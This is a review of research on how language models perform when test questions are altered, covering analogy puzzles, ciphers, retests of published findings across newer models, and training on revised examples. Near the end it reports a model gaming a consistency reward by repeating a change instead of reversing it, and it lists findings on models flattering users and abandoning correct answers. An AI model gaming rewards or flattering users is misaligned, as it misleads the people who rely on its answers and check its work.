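Besides memorised answers or a general skill, a model may have a narrower skill that depends on familiar conditions. For example, a typist slows down on a foreign keyboard because their skill depends on a familiar layout, not because they had been recalling memorised sentences.

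A little algebra shows how much a drop leaves open. Suppose that the two versions are equally hard, that a model solves a share *g* of the questions by a method that works on both, and that it gets a share *r* of the rest by some route that works only on the originals. Then:

original accuracy = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

altered accuracy = *g*

If the model scores 90% on the originals and 60% on the variants, *g* is 60% and *r* is 75%. Two-thirds of its correct answers to the originals (60 of every 90) would then have come from the general method, despite the 30-point drop. The calculation doesn't show what the other route was.

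| Explanation | What happens | Control that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item | The model reproduces an answer it met in training | New questions of the same kind and difficulty; a check of whether wrong answers repeat the original's answer |
| Skill tied to its usual form | The model can solve new questions, but only in a familiar form | New questions in both the familiar and the unfamiliar form |
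| Greater difficulty | The altered version needs more steps, or harder ones | Edits that make the question easier, as in the unpuzzles; a tool that carries out the extra step |
| Ambiguity | The altered question has a second defensible answer | People who solve it without the answer key; a check of whether wrong answers follow a valid rule |
| Chance | Some answers would have changed anyway | Repeated runs of the originals and a paired test |

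Several of these can contribute to one drop. In the school mathematics tests, for instance, larger numbers and ambiguous distractors both lowered scores.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, defend a position close to the second row. They argue that models extrapolate from their training data, with the prompt steering them to the relevant part. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can answer 12 by inferring that each sum includes an extra 1. A system that only repeated common text would write 11. They take the lower scores on changed rules as evidence that this extrapolation has limits. That is plausible, but they offer no independent measure of how far a task is from the training data. Without one, they can explain any success as a short extrapolation and any failure as a long one.

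### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers have debated these explanations in most detail for letter-string analogies. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students a range of analogy problems, including these. GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

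In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so nobody could assume they were new to GPT-3. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and made the letters move two places instead of one. GPT-3 then scored under 10% on four of the six kinds of problem, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 still did well on the other two kinds, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which require only letters already in the string.

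Lewis and Mitchell ran a similar test with 136 people, which *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises. They then recruited 263 people for a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), in which they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. A complication is a further difference between the example and the problem, such as a reversed or longer string.

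| | No complications | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse on the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. The averages probably understate this gap, because symbol problems made up 14% of the people's questions but only 2% of the models'. On the hardest problems, neither people nor models lost much when the alphabet changed, but their scores were already too low to fall much further, so this doesn't show robustness.

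### Was it the counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's first test. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position by precise counting, which language models are known to do badly. On this view, the models could identify the analogy but could not do the extra counting.

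To test this, they gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. Without the tool, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but with it they found no significant difference. GPT-4 mostly used the code to look up positions in the shuffled alphabet, without being told to. It did almost as well on another newly shuffled alphabet, so recall of published problems is an unlikely explanation.

The errors that Webb and colleagues list imply the following scores for GPT-4 with code. There were ten problems in each cell.

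| Kind of problem | Correct, interval of one letter | Correct, interval of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that breaks the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |
| Total (of 60) | 40 | 30 |

GPT-4's one success in extending a sequence by two letters fits the counting explanation. It ran code to measure the interval in that problem, but assumed an interval of one in the nine it got wrong. Counting doesn't explain why it failed all 20 problems with a letter out of sequence.

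Some of those failures came from ambiguous problems, where finding a different valid rule does not show that a model cannot reason by analogy. In one sorting problem, the shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w, and x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The solver must apply the same change to h r q a j. The expected answer is j r q a h, which follows the order of the shuffled alphabet. But the example also fits a simpler rule, swapping the second and fourth letters, which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, including 16 of the 20 errors on out-of-sequence letters. People do this too. Webb and colleagues found that alternative rules accounted for 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's first test.

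However, the code experiment has a serious confound. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write out its reasoning when it could run code, but told it to give only the answer when it could not. The improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. The experiment lacked a control in which GPT-4 could reason at length but not run code. The finding that GPT-4 matched people is also imprecise, because 120 problems are too few to rule out a gap of several points.

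Lewis and Mitchell argue that the task doesn't require counting. One shuffled alphabet contains the runs b f z t n and p d i c s. If b f z t changes to b f z n, a solver can change p d i c in the same way by seeing that s comes after c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter in the new order. In their comprehension check, GPT-4 always correctly named the letter after a given one, even for letters that had moved, and it correctly named the letter before 97% of the time. Counting is therefore a poor explanation for its failures on problems that involve only neighbouring letters, though it remains a reasonable one for intervals of two.

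Lewis and Mitchell also ran a test that doesn't use the alphabet. It alters a puzzle invented by Webb and colleagues, a three-by-three grid of digits such as 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. One variant replaces the digits with symbols, and another moves the blank.

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
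| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

The models' scores barely changed when symbols replaced the digits, even though remembered answers would then have been useless. The comparison is not exact, because the symbol set left out puzzles based on counting up or down. GPT-4's score fell by 33 points when the blank was moved, although it could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple grid. When the blank comes last, the model only has to continue the text, an advantage it loses when the blank is elsewhere. These results are strong evidence that the skill is tied to the puzzles' usual form, but only weak evidence that the models memorised particular puzzles.

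GPT-3's success on ordinary letter strings therefore did not show a skill that carries over to any alphabet, nor did the later failures show that models had memorised the answers. It remains unclear how much GPT-4 gained from code and how much from being allowed to reason. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested only immediate answers, so their results don't show what models can do when they reason before answering.

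Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on scores. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes copying internal values from a problem with one letter-string rule into a problem with another, to find which parts of the model carry the rule. The experiment used the ordinary alphabet, so it does not settle the dispute, but familiarity seems to matter even with that alphabet. After two worked examples, a Gemma model produced the correct changed letter in only 23.6% of problems that required the previous letter of the alphabet. It largely solved problems that required the next letter, although both kinds take a single step.

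### When the right answer is improbable text

A model can do worse on some questions than on others even when they require the same operation and each have only one possible answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, predicted this, arguing that because developers train language models mainly to predict the next word, the models should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and when the task is common.

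Ciphers are a good test because a message's meaning should not affect how hard it is to decode. If each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, "Fgnl urer" decodes to "Stay here" and "Fgnl uner" to "Stay hare". Both require shifting eight letters, but a model is more likely to get "Stay here" right.

One way to understand this is to treat decoding as a guess that combines two kinds of evidence:

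probability of an answer ∝ fit with the cipher text × probability as ordinary text

If a model decodes perfectly, every wrong answer has a fit of zero and the second factor makes no difference. If its decoding is unreliable, the second factor can outweigh the first. For example, if "Stay hare" fits the cipher ten times better but "Stay here" is a thousand times more common, the model will assign "Stay here" a hundred times the probability. A person reading bad handwriting guesses the same way, and is usually right.

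The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model did much better than older models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy in decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The same pattern appeared when it reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin, and swapped words such as "the" with the word before them. On all four tasks, o1-preview also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

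The effect of a task's familiarity was much weaker. Older models were far better at some common tasks than at rare versions, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview scored 100% on the common acronym task and 99.9% on the rare one. But a difference can be hard to detect when scores are so close to the maximum, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the message was not highly probable.

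The two ciphers may differ slightly in difficulty. A shift of 13 gives the same result in either direction, because the alphabet has 26 letters, so a solver who shifts the wrong way still gets the right answer. With a shift of 12, the same mistake gives a wrong answer. This objection does not apply to the larger gap between probable and improbable sentences within one cipher.

Musawi and Lu also found that GPT-4o's accuracy usually fell from the first letter of an answer to the third, but stayed steady for English words with the familiar shift of three. They suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how particular English words look in that cipher. Extensive practice at that shift could produce the same pattern, so the result does not show whether GPT-4o recalled particular words or applied a well-practised skill.

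These findings make it harder to infer memorisation from a lower score. A sentence can be probable without appearing in the training data, so a model can be more likely to output it without having memorised it. When a question's rule is changed, the correct answer is often less probable as text than the familiar one, and this alone may explain part of the drop. Testers could check this by comparing scores on original and altered questions whose answers are about equally probable.

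Newer models may behave differently from o1-preview, which dates from September 2024. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 later models and found that the models largely no longer had difficulty with arithmetic in bases other than ten. This doesn't explain why the older models failed, because the later ones may have gained a more general skill or had more practice with unusual bases.

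### People do worse on unfamiliar material too

People also reason less well when the content is unfamiliar or hard to believe, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid, since the same form would prove that dogs are flowers. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) reported that language models show similar content effects.

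People's scores also fell in several of the experiments above. With a shuffled alphabet, Webb and colleagues' participants did significantly worse when the interval was two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell also tested analogies between stories, where the correct choice often resembled the original story sentence by sentence. When they paraphrased the correct choice to remove that resemblance, people's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 72%. With only 18 stories, they could not tell whether the paraphrasing really affected GPT-4 more than people.

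A lower score on unfamiliar material may show that a skill is unreliable or narrow without showing that it is absent. People also do worse on unfamiliar material, even though they can reason. Hodel and West, although critical of the claims for GPT-3, make a related point about comparing scores. Adults would probably beat children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy.

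The comparison has limits, because similar errors can have different causes. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a particular danger with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A textbook may give a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so a base model might continue a question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". Calling this a human-like bias would be misleading, because it is plausible text rather than a failed attempt at the right answer. The objection applies less to models trained to answer questions correctly.

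The size of the drop matters too. When the alphabet changed, people kept most of their accuracy on the simplest letter strings, but the models did not. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people can notice when a habit is misleading them and correct it, though their experiments did not test this.

A drop can still be harmful despite this comparison. If a tax rate changes and a payroll clerk applies last year's rate, the payslips are wrong however well the clerk understands percentages. The same is true of a model, and its mistake may affect far more people. Copies of the same model are also likely to fail on the same unfamiliar rule, whereas different clerks tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch one. Anyone relying on the answers needs to know how often the model fails, regardless of whether the cause is memory, a narrow skill or a bias towards more probable sentences.

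## Do the failures disappear with newer models or targeted training?

Developers have since replaced most of the models described above. Some of the failures are now rare, while others have only become smaller. Researchers have also tried to remove the failures by training models on altered questions, but how well this works depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the training examples.

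### Fifty findings tested again

Queen and Zou repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Besides altered questions, the findings cover many other topics, including flattery, social bias and safety.

They expressed each result as a relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of effect size against model release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

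| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Errors in arithmetic in other bases; miscounting letters; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse; errors on two-hop questions; invented facts in specialised fields |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judge models favouring their own text; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

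A two-hop question requires a model to join two facts, such as who wrote a novel and where that person was born. Queen and Zou describe the difficulty with these questions and the reversal curse as structural limits. Both problems have persisted longer than the trouble with arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, plausibly because a model can work through a sum in base 9 step by step but can't reason its way to a fact it fails to retrieve.

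UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that the expired findings held for about 16 months after publication on average, but the range was wide. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics problems about six weeks after researchers described the behavior.

### What an expired finding can hide

The threshold is one-fifth of the original effect, so a large effect can expire and still matter. If the measure is GPT-4's original gap of about 60 points between base 10 and base 9, the finding expires once the trend falls to about 12 points, which still means many wrong sums. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples had already reduced its gap to about that level in 2023. The verdicts therefore apply to the original set-ups, not to every way of prompting a model.

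A trend can also hide failures that persist in individual models. Suppose the five newest models have relative effects of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.7. Their average is 0.16, which is below the threshold, even though one model retains most of the original effect. Queen and Zou warn that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Invented references are an example. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, but some other recent models still did.

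People also keep using old models. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warns that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Research also lags behind model releases. Stephen Turner's commentary on Queen and Zou describes an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" on biology questions, but the AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

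Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, so the 44% figure is not an estimate for findings in general. Developers are likely to know about a famous failure and may train their models to avoid it, so an obscure failure could last longer. The differences between topics are also uncertain. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, compared with 17 of the other 41, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

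A separate retest found much less improvement. Philippe Laban's team gave models the same task either in one prompt or split over several messages, which should not affect the result. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that splitting the task caused a 39% loss in earlier models and a 33% loss in models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. However, the test used simple simulated users, and Laban suspects that real users would cause larger losses because they change their minds partway through.

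Repeating an experiment with its original prompts cannot show why a failure went away. The newer models may be more capable in general, or their developers may have trained them on the published questions or many similar ones. Researchers can better separate these explanations in experiments where they control the training.

### Training on revised examples

Kaushik and colleagues also used their revised film reviews and sentence pairs for training. Classifiers trained on original and revised reviews together did well on both kinds, and irrelevant features such as a film's genre influenced them less. This was encouraging, but the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, revised both the training and test reviews. The result therefore shows that the training repaired the failure it targeted, but does not establish that the classifiers became robust.

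Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether adding revised sentence pairs to SNLI training data has wider benefits in language inference. Because extra data of almost any kind tends to help, they compared models trained on SNLI with revisions to models trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The models trained with revisions generalised no better to other data, and some were less robust on difficult test examples.

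Joshi and He (2022) attributed this to editors changing only some of the features that bear on the answer. Suppose that each film review contains two signs of the writer's opinion, a verdict on the acting and a remark about whether the audience laughed. In the original reviews, the remark agrees with the writer's opinion 90% of the time. Workers then reverse every review by rewriting only the verdict on the acting. This flips the opinion but leaves the remark unchanged, so the two agree only 10% of the time in the revised reviews. Over the combined data they agree exactly 50% of the time, and a classifier learns to ignore the laughter, although it was good evidence. The classifier will then do worse than before on reviews that don't mention the acting.

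The edits can also add a misleading cue. If workers often produce a contradiction by inserting "not", a model trained on their revisions learns to associate "not" with contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues had found the same shortcut in the ordinary SNLI data.

On this account, revised examples help most when the edits are varied. Workers tend to change different words, so collecting several revisions of each review would cover more of the relevant features, though not those that no worker thought to change.

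These studies used classifiers that learned a single task. Current language models have much broader training, so a small set of edits is less likely to determine everything they learn about a task. But extra training can still fix one fault and cause another, as it did when Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on "None of the above" questions.

### Imitating solutions or rewarding answers

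How a model learns from altered material may matter as much as the material. Vashishtha and colleagues compared two training methods, using short computer programs with a hidden number. Their questions are counterfactual in Pearl's sense, so they do not test rewording or changed rules. However, they give unusually clear evidence about transfer because the researchers controlled which forms of question the models saw in the extra training.

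One of their generated programs takes an input *x* and a hidden whole number *r* from 2 to 8. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. If *x* is more than 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5, and *r* × *x* otherwise. Suppose an input of 10 returned −4, and the model must work out what an input of 20 would have returned. Since *r* − 10 is −4, *r* is 6, and the answer is 6 × 20, or 120. A model that assumed *r* was 4 would answer 20 + 4, or 24.

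The training programs used only simple if-else conditions like these. The researchers then tested the models on new programs of that form and on three forms not used in the extra training: longer programs with conditions nested inside one another, programs with several hidden numbers, and programs with a "while" loop, which repeats a step until a condition fails.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Reinforcement learning instead rewarded the model's own correct answers. Some questions have more than one possible answer because several hidden numbers fit the first result. The scores below count only responses that gave every possible answer.

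| Model | If-else (trained) | Longer if-else | Several hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| After imitation | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| After imitation | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
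| The larger model that wrote the solutions | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |

Imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 45 points on the form of program it was trained on, 14 on longer programs and 5 on programs with several hidden numbers, but lowered it by about a point on loops. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the same four tests by 54, 30, 18 and 5 points. Both methods helped less as the programs became less like the training examples, but reinforcement learning kept more of its benefit.

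In the programming tests, Vashishtha and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested each on three unfamiliar forms. Imitation lowered the score in only two of those nine cases, both with loops and both by about a point, so their summary that imitation lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is too strong for these results. They also tested the models on word problems with a hidden quantity, like the one about catering fees, although the extra training had contained only programs. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on these problems at every model size, and by more in the larger models, while imitation did not help.

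Reinforcement learning also had limited success. It more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score on loops, but the model still got 92% of those questions wrong. The larger model got 63.1% right, so the questions were not impossible. The model that imitated its solutions had evidently not learned whatever allowed the larger model to handle loops.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had o4-mini rate the plan and the calculations in each model's written reasoning. Even on unfamiliar programs, models trained by reinforcement learning kept to the right plan, which was to infer the hidden number, change the input and compute the result. But their calculations got worse, especially with loops or several hidden numbers. Models trained by imitation tended to abandon the plan when a program looked complicated. Some tried every possible hidden number, while others assumed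 one.

These results come from one family of small models and one source of worked solutions, so they don't show that reinforcement learning always transfers better. Its benefits also depend on what the training rewards. Chen and colleagues' models had learned ordinary competition mathematics through reinforcement learning, but they solved fewer than half of the problems in which a familiar rule had changed.

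### Changing a question and changing it back

A model can also check its own work on altered questions without being given the correct answers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, call their version of this double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, makes up a change to it and answers the changed question, then reverses the change and answers again. The first and last answers should match.

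In the pencil problem, a model might answer 36 for three boxes, change the number to four and answer 48, then change it back and answer 36 again. A model that wrongly counts 10 pencils per box would also pass, with answers of 30, 40 and 30. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage because the check separates the ability to handle a change from the ability to solve the original problem correctly.

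The check is a weak measure of either ability because it ignores the middle answer. A model that answered 36, 50 and 36 would also pass. In the standard version, the model writes all three answers in one response, so it could copy its first answer as its last. Lin and colleagues suggest generating the steps separately when copying is a concern, though this takes more compute.

The procedure's main practical use is choosing between answers. The model repeats it until its first and last answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Lin and colleagues tried this with six Llama, Phi and Qwen models on altered GSM8K problems, some with an irrelevant statement and some with an added condition that changes the reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds, except that Qwen models did worse than usual on problems with irrelevant statements. The worked examples in the prompt seem to have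 disrupted Qwen's normal way of reasoning, since its accuracy improved on both kinds when the researchers replaced the examples with plain instructions.

The procedure did not help on every task. On altered programming questions, it made the Llama models more accurate but the others less so. On ordinary GSM8K problems, it improved little or not at all on the worked examples alone. Lin and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of GSM8K, but the models may also have had few errors left that this kind of check could catch.

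Part of the improvement on altered problems may come from the extra attempts. With nearly four attempts per question and three answers per attempt, the method produced about twelve answers, while the comparison models gave one. A fairer comparison would let those models answer twelve times and take the most common answer. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the reversed change contributes.

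Lin and colleagues also used agreement as a reward in further training, which produced slightly larger gains on the altered GSM8K problems. They trained on the test questions, without the correct answers, so these gains do not show that the training would carry over to new questions. A model can also easily exploit the reward by making its last answer match its first, and the researchers had to stop training early to prevent this. When they trained a small Llama model for longer, it got one original question wrong, changed the question, and then repeated the change instead of reversing it.

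### When a test becomes training material

A new type of variant is informative partly because the model has not been trained on it. If a developer trains a model on thousands of school problems with distractor clauses, a high score on new problems of that kind could mean that the model now identifies which facts matter, or that it has learned to ignore any sentence that looks like an afterthought. A model with the second habit would score well on a test made up only of distractors, but it would answer 36 instead of 31 if the pencil problem ended with "Ana takes five of them away".

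The smallest Qwen model's extra training included simple if-else programs. On these, it scored 44.4% after imitation and 20.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on all three forms the training had left out, but a developer who tested only if-else programs would choose imitation and miss this advantage.

Keeping the test questions secret does not solve this problem. A program that generates test variants from templates can generate training examples just as easily, and anyone who has read a published description of a variant can write more like it. A model could therefore have been trained on thousands of examples of a type of change even if none of the test questions were included, and outsiders usually cannot check whether this happened.

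Researchers who control the training can withhold whole types of change instead of individual questions. For example, they might train on reworded problems and distractor clauses, and test separately on changed rules. It helps to test several degrees of unfamiliarity, as Vashishtha and colleagues did, because the result can depend heavily on which unfamiliar test is chosen. In their study, imitation would have looked fairly successful if tested only on longer if-else programs, and useless if tested only on loops.

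Training on the expected changes may be enough for a product with a narrow purpose. If customers often paste irrelevant order details into their questions, a company can train a model on such messages and test it on new ones. The score fairly estimates how well the model will handle that kind of message, but gives little indication of how well it will handle a change in the company's refund policy.
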